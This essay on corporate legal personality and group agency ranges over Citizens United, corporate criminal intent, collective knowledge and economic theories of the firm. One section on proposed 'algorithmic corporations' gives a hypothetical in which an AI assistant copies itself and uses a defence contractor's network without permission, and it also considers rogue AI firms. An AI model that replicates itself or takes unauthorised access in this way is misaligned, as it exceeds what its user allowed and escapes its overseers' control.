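In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), John Dewey argued that judges should decide whether to grant a corporation a particular right by asking what would follow from granting it, instead of deducing the answer from the nature of a corporation. He thought that "person" in law means whatever lawmakers and judges make it mean, and could simply refer to anything that bears rights and duties. He also noticed that people had used each theory of corporate personality for opposite purposes. Some had ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them pay damages, and others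 to protect them from outside control.

The fiction theory has a similarly mixed record. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that New Hampshire could not rewrite the college's charter, because the charter was a contract. Yet he also called a corporation "an artificial being" that exists only in law, which might suggest that the state that creates a corporation can change it at will.

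Dewey's argument is convincing about rights such as property and speech, where the same theory can support either side. But facts about agency can still be useful to a judge. A fine is supposed to change what a company does next, and it will do so only if the company registers the loss and plans differently. The fine's effect on the company's conduct is one of the consequences Dewey wanted judges to examine.

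### Citizens United and the attempt to get round it

During the 2008 presidential primaries, Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer cable viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton. Federal law barred corporations and unions from paying for such broadcasts out of their general funds shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down this restriction 5–4.

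Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned in his majority opinion that the First Amendment protects speech, that Congress may not suppress political speech because of who the speaker is, and that voters have an interest in hearing it. He did not rely on the claim that corporations are people, though popular accounts often say the Court did. He described corporations as "associations of citizens", the language of the aggregate theory, and denied that independent spending corrupts candidates. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that corporations have no beliefs or desires of their own, and wondered "who" is speaking when a business corporation places an advertisement. Neither justice examined how Citizens United made its decisions, so a shell with a bank account would have had the same right to buy the broadcast as a group with a sophisticated planner.

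Several American states are now trying to reach a different result by changing what is in the bundle. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, sets out the legal theory in *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant*. He urges states to use their authority over corporate powers, arguing that states create corporations and grant them those powers, and that no court has ever held that the powers must include spending on elections. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*, that this is "redefinition" rather than regulation.

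Hawaii was the first state to enact such a law, in May 2026. On November 3, Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, by 65% to 34%, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The initiative denies corporations, nonprofits and trade associations the power to spend money on candidates or ballot measures. An organisation that breaks the rule can lose the privileges Montana grants it, including limited liability. Political action committees and news coverage are exempt.

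Neither law is in force yet. Montana's takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes, and Hawaii's on July 1. The Montana Republican Party and several nonprofits sued on election day. Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, notes that the party isn't a corporation but claims the law injures it because it benefits from corporate spending. O'Brien (2026), in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, reports that the group behind the initiative has asked to join the case to defend the measure. In Hawaii, one judge has both lawsuits against the law and had ruled on neither by November 13, according to Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, a page run by the law's supporters.

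Elsewhere the idea has mostly stalled. Skinner reports in *States Chart Path to Make Supreme Court's Citizens United Ruling Obsolete* that bills in California, Georgia, Kansas and Maryland died in committee, and that one in Connecticut got out of committee but no further. California's legislature did pass a resolution encouraging states to limit corporate political spending, but it has no legal force.

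Moore's argument is the fiction theory in a form that favours the state. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, objects that a state can't make corporations give up constitutional protections in return for the benefits of incorporation. Kennedy's opinion supports Smith because it contains almost the same principle. The Court also struck down an older Montana ban on corporate election spending in 2012, though that law was an ordinary prohibition. Moore's theory is also harder to apply to companies from other states. Both new laws cover them if they do business locally, but Montana didn't create a company chartered in Delaware, so it's harder to say that Montana is only deciding which powers to give its own creation.

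### Whose intention counts as the company's

Criminal law is different because many crimes require intent or knowledge. A court trying a company for fraud has to decide what can serve as the company's state of mind, and courts have done this in different ways.

American federal courts use the broadest rule. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway's traffic managers had given illegal rebates to a sugar shipper, and the Supreme Court held that their acts could make the company guilty of a crime. An employee's crime now generally counts as the company's if it was committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

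This rule can attribute to a company an intention that the company had tried to prevent. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local tourism association. Company policy forbade this, and his superiors had told him not to do it. He admitted that he had disobeyed them out of anger at the supplier's representative. An appeal court still upheld Hilton's conviction. The rule may give companies a reason to supervise their staff, but it doesn't test whether a company has a planner, because the court attributed to Hilton the choice of an employee who had ignored the hotel's procedures.

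English judges traditionally looked only at a company's most senior people when deciding whether the company itself was at fault. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because its manager had failed to check. Tesco escaped conviction by showing that its directors had set up a proper system of supervision and that the manager was at fault. The House of Lords held that a branch manager wasn't part of the company's *directing mind*, which normally consisted of the board and a few people to whom it had delegated full control.

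The directing mind sounds like a planner, but the test assumes that the planner's place in the company matches the organisation chart. People well below the board often make the important choices, as in the examples of the airline's fares and the plant closure. Prosecutors also found large companies harder to convict than small ones, because a shop owner usually knows about a fraud in the shop, while a chairman may know nothing about one in a distant division.

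Parliament widened the test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, an organisation in the United Kingdom commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a *senior manager* commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, extends the test to every criminal offence.

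The head of an airline's revenue department would probably qualify as a senior manager under the newer test, though not as the airline's directing mind under the older rule. The newer test is therefore better at reaching the person who actually does the planning. But one manager must still commit the whole offence. If a harmful policy results from the work of three departments, and no manager in any of them intends it, the court has nobody whose guilt it can attribute to the company.

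Some statutes avoid this problem by examining the organisation instead of a person. Under the same 2023 Act, a large organisation can be guilty if someone working for it commits fraud for its benefit and it lacked reasonable procedures to prevent this. Australia's federal criminal code goes further by allowing prosecutors to prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Of these rules, the Australian one comes nearest to a test for an objective, because a court applying it could consider whether managers punished or rewarded violations, which is close to asking what the company corrects.

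### What a bank knows

Knowledge raises a different problem, because it may be split between employees. Between 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Each time, he gave one teller several cheques, none for more than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals totalling more than $10,000, but it hadn't reported these.

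In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a second knew another, the bank knew both. An appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and could otherwise escape liability by dividing up their knowledge too. The court also found evidence that individual staff had understood the requirement, so the conviction may not have depended on adding their knowledge together.

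A sum of this kind isn't a model under the persistence criterion. Suppose a teller knows about the withdrawals, a lawyer knows the rule, and no procedure connects them. Either could have known something different without changing what the bank did, so the bank has no model that contains this information. If a computer combined the cheques and alerted the lawyer, the same two facts would be part of the bank's model.

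So *collective knowledge* makes more sense as a duty than as a description of what a corporation knows. It gives a bank a reason to connect what its employees know separately. Other American judges have been wary of extending it. In *United States v. Science Applications International*, a 2010 case about false claims for government money, an appeals court refused to establish the required state of mind by combining innocent pieces of knowledge held by different employees.

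English courts also refused to combine the faults of several people. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep. Captains had earlier asked for warning lights on the bridge, and managers had refused, so the company had received the information it needed but hadn't changed its plans. At the company's manslaughter trial in 1990, the judge accepted that a company could commit the crime but stopped the case because the prosecution couldn't show that any sufficiently senior individual was guilty of it. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury can now consider how senior management organised the company's activities as a whole, without first finding any individual manager guilty.

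### The case for limited rights and duties

List and Pettit think that cases like the ferry show why a group agent should have duties of its own. Each employee may have a partial excuse, such as ignorance or pressure from above, so blaming individuals leaves much of the harm unaccounted for. If nobody could hold the group responsible, people would have a reason to organise so that no individual bears much of the blame. They add that holding a group responsible can help make it responsible, because the group may then set up the procedures it needs to meet the standard it is held to.

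A group that owes duties also needs some rights. It can't pay compensation unless it can own property, and it can't promise to do better unless it can make contracts. But List and Pettit don't think a group agent deserves the same respect as a human being. They think its rights should depend on how those rights affect individuals, so a company might be entitled to own a factory but not to vote.

*The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) agrees that non-reductionist views in the philosophy of mind support the claim that group agents are fit to bear rights and duties, but questions the value of granting them. For example, a company may be able to exercise a right to lobby ministers even if no one is better off for its having that right.

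A more fundamental objection is that we may not need the theory of group agency to decide which rights a company gets. If the effects on individuals settle this, we could ask about those effects directly, as Dewey recommended, and grant or refuse each right whether or not the company is an agent. It's also unclear how the theory would restrain corporate power. A company that can own property and make contracts is able to compensate the people it harms, but it can use the same powers to hire better lawyers than they can.

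This objection seems correct for rights, since a shell company can usefully own a flat, but it is weaker for duties. We can make a shell company pay for breaching a duty, but we can't expect it to change its behaviour as a result, so agency matters whenever a duty is meant to change what an organisation does. Even then, the penalty may harm the wrong people. If a court fines a hospital for neglect, the hospital may respond as the court hoped and still have less money for nurses in the meantime.

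### Corporations for AI systems

All these rules assume that the wrongdoer will still be there when the victim sues. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that AI agents will be. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults programs from other developers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these programs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible or even how many agents there were.

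Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, trace part of the difficulty to the language models such agents run on. A model keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless someone supplies it again, and it can give different answers to the same request. External memory helps only partly. They observe that a human agent's identity is anchored in a body, and a corporation's in stable institutional practices such as law.

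Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI agents the same kind of anchor. An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. At a minimum, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners, who would normally have limited liability.

The A-corp would act through a digital key. The AI system that holds the main key could issue restricted permissions to others, for example letting one copy inspect the network's settings without changing them and another spend up to $100. Anything signed with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp couldn't plead that a subordinate had exceeded its role. A court would therefore check the signature and follow the chain of permissions back to the A-corp and its owners, without needing to find a directing mind or combine what different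 parts of the organization knew.

That would give victims a solvent party to sue, or at least a named one. Arbel and colleagues also want to deter the AI systems themselves, and a name isn't enough for that. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. To deter AI systems, a penalty must likewise fall on whichever cluster of systems shares the goal behind the offence, and no registrar can see which systems belong to which cluster.

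Their solution is to let the systems sort themselves. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and in this scheme the A-corp would own both. A keyholder would have a strong reason to give wide permissions only to systems that share its goals, since others might spend the assets on something else. Keyholders who judged badly would run out of money, and their A-corps would disappear. The surviving A-corps would tend to be coherent agents that take care to avoid incurring damages. Arbel and colleagues stress that this doesn't require AI systems to feel fear or desire, only to behave as if they were pursuing goals.

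The legal half of the proposal is the more secure. Registration can provide a lasting property owner and party to contracts, even if every program inside is replaced each week. But a shell company has this kind of persistence too. The claim that a lasting *objective* would follow is much more speculative. If a keyholder passed the key to a system with different aims, creditors would still be dealing with the same A-corp, but a different agent would be running it. Human firms are under similar financial pressure, and many still behave like Cyert and March's coalition, pursuing inconsistent goals for years. Bankruptcy also removes the A-corps that lose money, which are not necessarily the ones that do harm.

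Confiscation deters a system that expects to need its assets later, but not one that could get everything it wants from a single crime. Arbel and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that lawful trade would make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue. They also accept that registration would eventually have to be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no say in whether the vehicle is registered, and someone buying illegal goods may prefer an anonymous seller. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has instead proposed banning businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be most useful to criminals.

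### Persons that don't plan, and planners that aren't persons

A shell company is the most common legal person that isn't an agent, but a river can be one too. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the river. Two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the tribes, act and speak in its name and can make plans for it. Like Hobbes's bridge, the river itself has no model of its surroundings and makes no choices.

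Giving such a thing duties is awkward. In the same year, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons, with state officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear who would have to compensate people if the rivers flooded. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. A river can't take more care after a flood, so somebody else has to carry out any duty imposed on it.

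Other groups, such as the smuggling ring, seem able to plan but aren't legal persons. Courts have sometimes treated such a group as a party to a lawsuit when it was organised enough. The union in the *Taff Vale* case (1901) wasn't a corporation, but the House of Lords allowed a railway company to sue it in its registered name over a strike, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages. Parliament reversed the decision's effect five years later by protecting unions from such claims.

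A looser movement may not count as a party to a lawsuit. In 2017 a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed an injured police officer's claim against Black Lives Matter because he considered it a social movement that, like the civil rights movement, could not be sued. The legal answer may well match the answer about agency here, since a movement whose supporters organise their own protests in different cities has many planners but perhaps none for the whole movement. A movement with a national council that chose its targets and moved its volunteers between cities would be a much better candidate for agency, even if it had never registered as a legal entity.

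A gang doesn't have to be a legal person for American prosecutors to deal with it. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970 makes it a crime to conduct the affairs of an "enterprise" through a pattern of racketeering, and an enterprise can be a group of people associated in fact but not as a legal entity. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a loose group of thieves who stole from banks' night-deposit boxes in several states during the 1990s. They had no leader or long-term plan, and recruited extra people for particular jobs. The Court held that such an enterprise needs a purpose and relationships among its members, and must last long enough to pursue that purpose. It doesn't need a name, fixed roles or a chain of command, and it can make decisions case by case.

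These conditions partly resemble the persistence criterion, though they require much less of the planner. But the enterprise was only an element of the crime. The defendant was Edmund Boyle, who went to prison, and the group was not a legal entity that a court could dissolve.

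## How economists treat the firm

A court needs a party it can hold liable, but an economist usually wants to predict something, such as what will happen to the price of bread when flour gets more expensive. Economists have made such predictions with two very different models of the firm. One treats the firm as a single decision-maker with perfect judgement, and the other treats it as a set of contracts among individuals, which makes no choices itself.

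### The firm that picks a quantity

In the simplest textbook theory, a firm that can't influence the market price solves one problem:

$$\max_q \; p\,q - c(q).$$

Here $p$ is the price, $q$ is the quantity the firm makes and $c(q)$ is the total cost of making it. The firm should expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. Suppose a bakery sells loaves at £3, and baking $q$ loaves a day costs £50 plus £$q^2/200$. At 300 loaves, one more would cost about £3, so the bakery stops there and earns a profit of £400 a day. If the price rises to £4, it bakes 400 loaves.

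This equation assumes the firm has all three parts of an agent. The price and the cost function are the model, which the theory takes to be accurate. Profit is the objective. The planner is the instruction "max", and the theory assumes the firm always finds the most profitable quantity but does not describe how. The equation has no term for disruptions such as the head baker resigning or a fire in the accounts office, so the textbook firm passes every test of persistence by assumption.

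Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, describes the neoclassical firm as a set of feasible production plans, with a manager who picks the best one for the owners. He thinks the theory is very useful for working out how a firm responds to a sales tax or a wage rise. But it doesn't explain how people inside the firm organise production and settle conflicts, or why the firm is the size it is.

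### The firm that is only contracts

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, call the textbook firm a "black box" and look instead at the individuals inside it, who each want something different. They argue that most organisations are legal fictions that serve as a *nexus*, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. A bakery, for example, connects the baker's employment contract, the lease, the flour order, the bank loan and the sale of each loaf. Jensen and Meckling describe universities, hospitals, cities and the federal government in the same way.

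Jensen and Meckling compare a firm's behaviour to a market's, because both result from many people's conflicting aims coming into balance. They point out that we seldom imagine the wheat market has intentions, but we often make this mistake about organisations. They therefore think it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be.

The individuals in this theory still pursue their own interests as well as they can. Suppose the bakery's manager wants a grander office that costs £10,000 and earns nothing. If she owns the whole business, she bears the full cost. If she has sold nine tenths of the shares, she bears only £1,000 and is more likely to go ahead. The other shareholders can pay for an audit, and she can pay for some guarantee of her good conduct, but these measures usually don't remove the problem completely. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of both sides' spending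 on such measures and the remaining loss *agency costs*. Because of these costs, even a well-run firm won't pursue its owners' profit as single-mindedly as the textbook firm does.

The theory has greatly influenced lawyers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism*, which attacks it, counts more than 12,000 citations of these ideas in legal scholarship. Gindis (2009) objects that economists who hold such views either call the firm a fiction, and so deny that it exists, or reduce it to its parts.

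The comparison with a market also leaves out what the contracts contain. A contract to sell wheat fixes a quantity and a price, while the baker's contract requires her to do what the manager asks, within limits, and the manager may not know until the morning what that will be. A group of people can build a planner out of contracts like the baker's.

### Orders in place of prices

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, had already seen why this kind of contract matters. Economists of his time held that prices coordinate production, with workers moving into industries that pay more. But Coase observed that a workman who moves from one department to another in the same firm goes "because he is ordered to do so". He asked why anyone would give orders if prices could coordinate the work.

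Coase answered that using prices costs something. The bakery's owner could buy each hour of kneading separately, but she would have to find out the going rate and strike a new bargain every morning. A single contract under which the baker accepts directions is cheaper. Giving directions also has costs, which grow as the owner supervises more people and makes more mistakes. He thought a firm would expand until organising one more transaction inside it cost as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

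This puts Coase's view between the textbook view and the nexus of contracts. He describes the firm as a set of agreements, but these agreements let somebody compare different uses of the staff and choose one. A market has no such process. Coase shows that there is planning inside firms, but he attributes it to the person giving directions, whom he calls the entrepreneur, and he doesn't show that it would continue without that person.

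Hart reports that Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz questioned what special authority an employer has over a worker if the only penalty for refusing an instruction is the end of the relationship. An employer can tell a worker what to do and dismiss her if she refuses, but a shopper can equally tell a grocer what to stock and go elsewhere if he refuses.

Hart argues that employers have power over workers because they control the firm's physical assets, along with others such as patents and client lists. A grocer who loses a customer still has his shop, but a baker who loses her job leaves behind the ovens and the order book, which the bakery can give to her replacement. Hart's main example is General Motors' 1926 purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies for it. Before the purchase, Fisher could refuse to supply extra bodies and deny General Motors the use of its factory. Afterwards, Fisher's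 managers could withhold only their own labour, and General Motors could replace them.

Owning assets therefore helps a firm replace a planner it has lost, though the new manager still has to know how to use them. Hart notes that divisions of large firms often charge one another for goods, so some firms make considerable use of prices as well as orders internally.

### Profit without a planner

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can treat firms *as if* they were maximising their expected returns, even though most managers don't solve equations to decide how much to produce. An expert billiard player doesn't calculate angles either, but we can predict his shots well by supposing that he does. Friedman thought firms behave as if they were maximising returns because those that do so prosper, while others lose the resources they need to continue.

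Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made a more careful version of this argument. He argued that a firm facing an uncertain future can't even try to choose the action with the highest profit. One plan may have a higher average return but a greater risk of ruin than another, and a manager told to maximise profit wouldn't know which to prefer. The firms that survive are those that actually make a profit, for whatever reason. They need only do better than their real competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners are slow. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out, this is a weaker conclusion than Friedman's, since the best of the available firms may be far from the best possible.

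Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers planned their route. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will move there too, even though no driver changes route.

The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose 240 drinks machines are each a separate firm, and each has a painted price that nobody ever changes. A can costs the firm 50p, and rent is £60 a week. A contractor refills the machines, removes some that lose money, and uses the profits from the others to install copies of them, at the same prices, on vacant sites.

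| Price | Cans sold per week | Weekly profit | Yearly change in number | Machines at the start | Machines after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | 100 | −£10 | Halves | 80 | 10 |
| £1.50 | 80 | £20 | Doubles | 80 | 640 |
| £2.00 | 40 | £0 | None | 80 | 80 |

A third of the machines charge the most profitable of the three prices at the start, and 88% do after three years. No machine has a model of demand or compares one price with another, and the contractor follows a rule about cash without considering what a different price would earn. An economist who knew only the prices and the sales figures might still conclude that these firms understood their customers.

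Suppose the cost of a can rises from 50p to £1. All three kinds of machine will lose money and eventually disappear, because none of them can respond. A firm with a working planner could look for a cheaper supplier or a site with lower rent. The persistence criterion is about this kind of survival, in which a firm keeps its own parts working. The spread of the £1.50 machines is instead the survival of a *type*, and each machine would score zero for its model and its planner.

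A firm's long survival is not good evidence of planning either. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may have done so through skill, but we can't rule out luck without knowing how many similar businesses started and what risks they took.

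### What selection needs

The drinks machine example assumes that each machine keeps its price from year to year. If somebody repainted each machine every January with one of the three prices at random, the machines that did well last year would be no more likely than the others to charge £1.50 this year, and about a third would have each price however many years the process ran. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, raised essentially this objection against Friedman, who had allowed that a firm's behaviour might be random. Selection can favour a way of behaving only if firms that have it tend to keep it. Profitable firms must also grow, because a firm whose owner is content with one shop may never displace its rivals. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, extends the critique by questioning what rational or maximising behaviour means.

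Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, proposed that a firm's *routines* are the lasting trait. Much of a routine is unwritten, so it is hard to change and hard for a rival to copy exactly. Alchian had given imitation a similar role, arguing that firms copy the pricing rules and accounting ratios of successful competitors, and that their copying errors sometimes produce something better.

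Selection requires persistence, but what persists can be either a fixed response or a method for working out new ones. A shop that always sets prices 40% above cost has a lasting trait and hardly any planner. If a shop instead re-estimates demand each month, that method is its lasting trait, even though its prices keep changing.

Even if firms' traits persist, selection may not favour the firms that maximise profit. Blume and Easley (2007) review several results on this in *Market Competition and Selection*. In Nelson and Winter's model, which has fixed prices, profit maximisers reinvest their earnings, grow fastest and take over the market. But Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out any cash above a certain level, so a long enough run of bad years will bankrupt it. A firm that holds on to more cash earns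 less for its owners but is more likely to survive.

Prices may also change as some firms grow and others shrink, and this can alter which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones as a result. Friedman's argument therefore works under some conditions, but it isn't enough to establish that the firms we see are maximising anything, which requires looking at what they do.

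### One price for every neighbourhood

Supermarkets are a good place to look, because their tills record every sale. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, used such records to compare prices across the stores of American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. They also estimated how strongly each store's customers respond to price. On a standard model of demand, if $e$ is the percentage of sales that a store loses when it raises its price by 1%, and $c$ is the cost of an extra item, the most profitable price is

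$$p = c\,\frac{e}{e-1}.$$

For an item that costs the store $2, this gives a price of $3 where $e$ is 3 and $4 where $e$ is 2. A chain should therefore charge quite different prices in poor and rich neighbourhoods.

Most chains charged nearly the same price in all their stores, although the stores' customers and competition varied widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million of profit a year compared with optimal pricing. But the differences in average prices between chains broadly matched the formula, so chains in richer areas tended to set suitably higher prices overall.

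This is poor maximising, but it suggests a single planner more than a market. If store managers had set prices independently, we would expect prices to vary more between stores. Chains also link prices in distant places. During the Great Recession, shop prices in an American county responded to changes in house prices in faraway counties where the same chains had stores.

The firm may get something in return for part of the lost $16 million. In some theoretical models, firms that commit to one national price compete less fiercely and earn more. Managers may also worry that customers will resent paying more than people across town. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give particular weight to managerial inertia, which would mean the firm has a weak planner rather than a different objective. As with the umbrella firm, we can't tell which it is from the prices alone.

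Later research found a mistake that is harder to excuse. Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023) studied 3,500 products at 25 American retail chains and found that shoppers react to a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if it were more than 20 cents. The chains know about this effect, since they use many prices ending in 99. But they set prices as if it were much smaller, and Strulov-Shlain calculated that they lose between 1% and 4% of their potential gross profit as a result.

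Competition hasn't removed either habit, perhaps because the chains' competitors share them. The retailers, like the airline whose departments set fares that no fully rational decision-maker would have chosen, suggest that large firms do pursue revenue and profit, but with rules of thumb that earn them appreciably less than they could. The single-chooser assumption is probably good enough for predicting that supermarkets will raise prices when their costs rise, but it is much less reliable for predicting the price of a tin of soup in a particular store.

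### Owners who want different things

The textbook firm needs an objective as well as a planner, and economists usually take the objective from the owners. This is simple if the owners want only money. However, a shareholder in General Motors who is about to buy one of its cars may want low prices, and one who works there may want high wages. Shareholders may also have moral views about how the company makes its money.

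Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, model the last of these. A company can use a dirty method, which earns $150 and does $60 of damage to other people, or a clean one, which earns $100 and does none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight $\lambda$ between 0 (indifference) and 1 (counting a dollar of damage like a dollar of profit). A shareholder votes for the clean method if

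$$\lambda \times 60 > 150 - 100,$$

which means that $\lambda$ must be more than 5/6.

Suppose a company has three equal shareholders, with weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 1. The clean method wins by two votes to one. If the second shareholder then sells to someone whose weight is 0.5, the dirty method wins instead. The outcome depends on the shareholder with the middle weight, so the sale changes the company's objective even though its staff, forecasts and factory stay the same.

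Friedman would reply that the company should earn the $150 and let shareholders give the money to good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this where a donation can do the same good at the same cost. But avoiding harm is often cheaper than undoing it. For example, if Walmart's shareholders are concerned about mass shootings, refusing to sell high-capacity magazines may achieve more than selling them and donating the profit to gun control.

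A takeover can give a company a different objective from the one its shareholders would vote for. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it uses the clean method and $150 if it uses the dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money offers $125 for the clean company and threatens to pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder reasons that one decision to sell won't affect the result, so even those who would have voted for the clean method accept. The bidder then switches to the dirty method and gains $25. Someone who bought the dirty company for $150 and cleaned it up would lose $50. Hart and Zingales call this tendency *amoral drift*, though they note that changes in American takeover law have weakened it.

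The model assumes that people feel responsible for harm only when their own choice could decide the matter, which won't be true of everyone. But shareholders do sometimes act on aims other than money. *The New Corporate Governance* reports a dramatic increase in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, including pressure for actions that may lower their company's market value. Shareholders may therefore have no shared objective until some procedure produces one, and whether it lasts depends on who holds the shares as well as who runs the firm.

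### What economic behaviour can tell us about agency

Firms are economic actors in the sense that, at least as a group, they buy, sell and respond to prices. The drinks machines do all of this without being agents. An economist's success in predicting how an industry behaves is therefore weak evidence that any particular firm in it is an agent.

Suppose wages rise in two towns, each with ten laundries of the same size. In the first town, every laundry cuts its staff from five to four. In the second, five laundries have six workers each and the other five have four. The laundries with six workers can't pay the higher wages and close. The average staff falls from five to four in both towns, as textbook theory predicts, but no laundry in the second town has changed its methods. Alchian used a similar case to argue that surveys of businessmen can't refute the theory, because it may still predict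 the industry's response correctly even if every businessman says he never adjusts his workforce.

To find out whether the laundries are agents, we have to follow each one separately. Those in the first town changed their behaviour, which selection alone can't explain. But they might have been copying a neighbour whose cuts seemed to work, so the first laundry to act is the most informative. If it changes its rota as soon as the government announces the wage rise, before its wage bill rises and with no rival to copy, it is probably acting on a forecast. If it does the same before the next wage rise, under a new manager, the planner is more likely to belong to the laundry than to have been the old manager alone.

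## How different institutions come out, and how the verdicts compare

A change of manager is a reasonable test for a laundry, but comparing very different institutions requires a disturbance that all of them could face. Suppose whoever is in charge leaves without warning, and newcomers replace half of the other members over the next five years.

The table rates how well the three parts of eight kinds of institution would survive the test of persistence. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these things. "Low" means that a part would break down or that it never existed. An economic actor here is a party that buys, sells and responds to prices as a single unit. The last column applies Pettit's account of group agents.

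| Institution | Model | Objective | Planner | Legal person? | Economic actor? | Group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed company | High | Middling | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founder-led firm with 30 staff | Middling | Low | Low | Usually | Yes | Doubtful |
| Shell company | Low | Low | Low | Yes | Barely | No |
| University | Middling | High | Middling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State | High | Middling | Middling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
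| Church | Middling | High | High | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Market | High | High | Low | No | No | No |
| Crowd | Low | Low | Low | No | No | No |

### Reasons for the ratings

A large listed company keeps its records, forecasts and software when its chief executive leaves, and the remaining staff can train newcomers. Its planner rates high because routine decisions, such as setting the airline's fares, don't depend on any one person, though mergers depend more on who holds the top jobs. Its objective is less likely to persist, since new leaders or shareholders may make different trade-offs.

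At the founder-led firm, the accounts and the staff's skills outlast the founder, but much of what she knew about the customers doesn't. She also chose the firm's aims and made its plans. Her heirs might sell the firm to a competitor or run it for whatever income it produces. The shell company's charter doesn't change, but that doesn't count in the company's favor here because nobody acts on the charter.

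A university keeps teaching, awarding degrees and protecting its reputation through almost any change of staff. Its lecturers know a great deal, but they take much of that knowledge with them when they leave. Its planner would survive a change of staff but is limited, because departments make many of the important decisions and the committees above them can resemble Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model of decision-making.

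A state with a permanent civil service keeps its tax records, maps and census when a government falls. A new government may reverse the old one's policies on trade or welfare, but deeper aims such as holding territory and collecting taxes rarely change. The planner gets only a middling rating because different branches of a state can block one another even when nobody has left. The United States government partly shut down for 43 days in late 2025 because Congress couldn't agree on funding. A state under one man's personal rule would rate lower on all three parts, and might look more like the founder-led firm.

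The Catholic Church has a planner that recovers. Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on May 8 under rules set by earlier popes. Bishops ran their dioceses as usual in the meantime. The Church's model rates lower because a church can be slow to respond to new facts, for example by keeping parishes open long after their congregations have shrunk. A small congregation that depends on one gifted preacher would get much worse ratings.

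If new traders replaced the current ones, the market's prices would work as before, but the market would still have no planner of its own. A crowd like the bathers on the beach has no procedures for newcomers to learn.

### Where the verdicts disagree

Legal status is the poorest guide to the ratings, for states as well as shell companies. Somalia remained a member of the United Nations through the years after 1991 when it had no working central government. Only about a dozen countries recognise Taiwan as a state, but it has an elected government, an army and its own currency.

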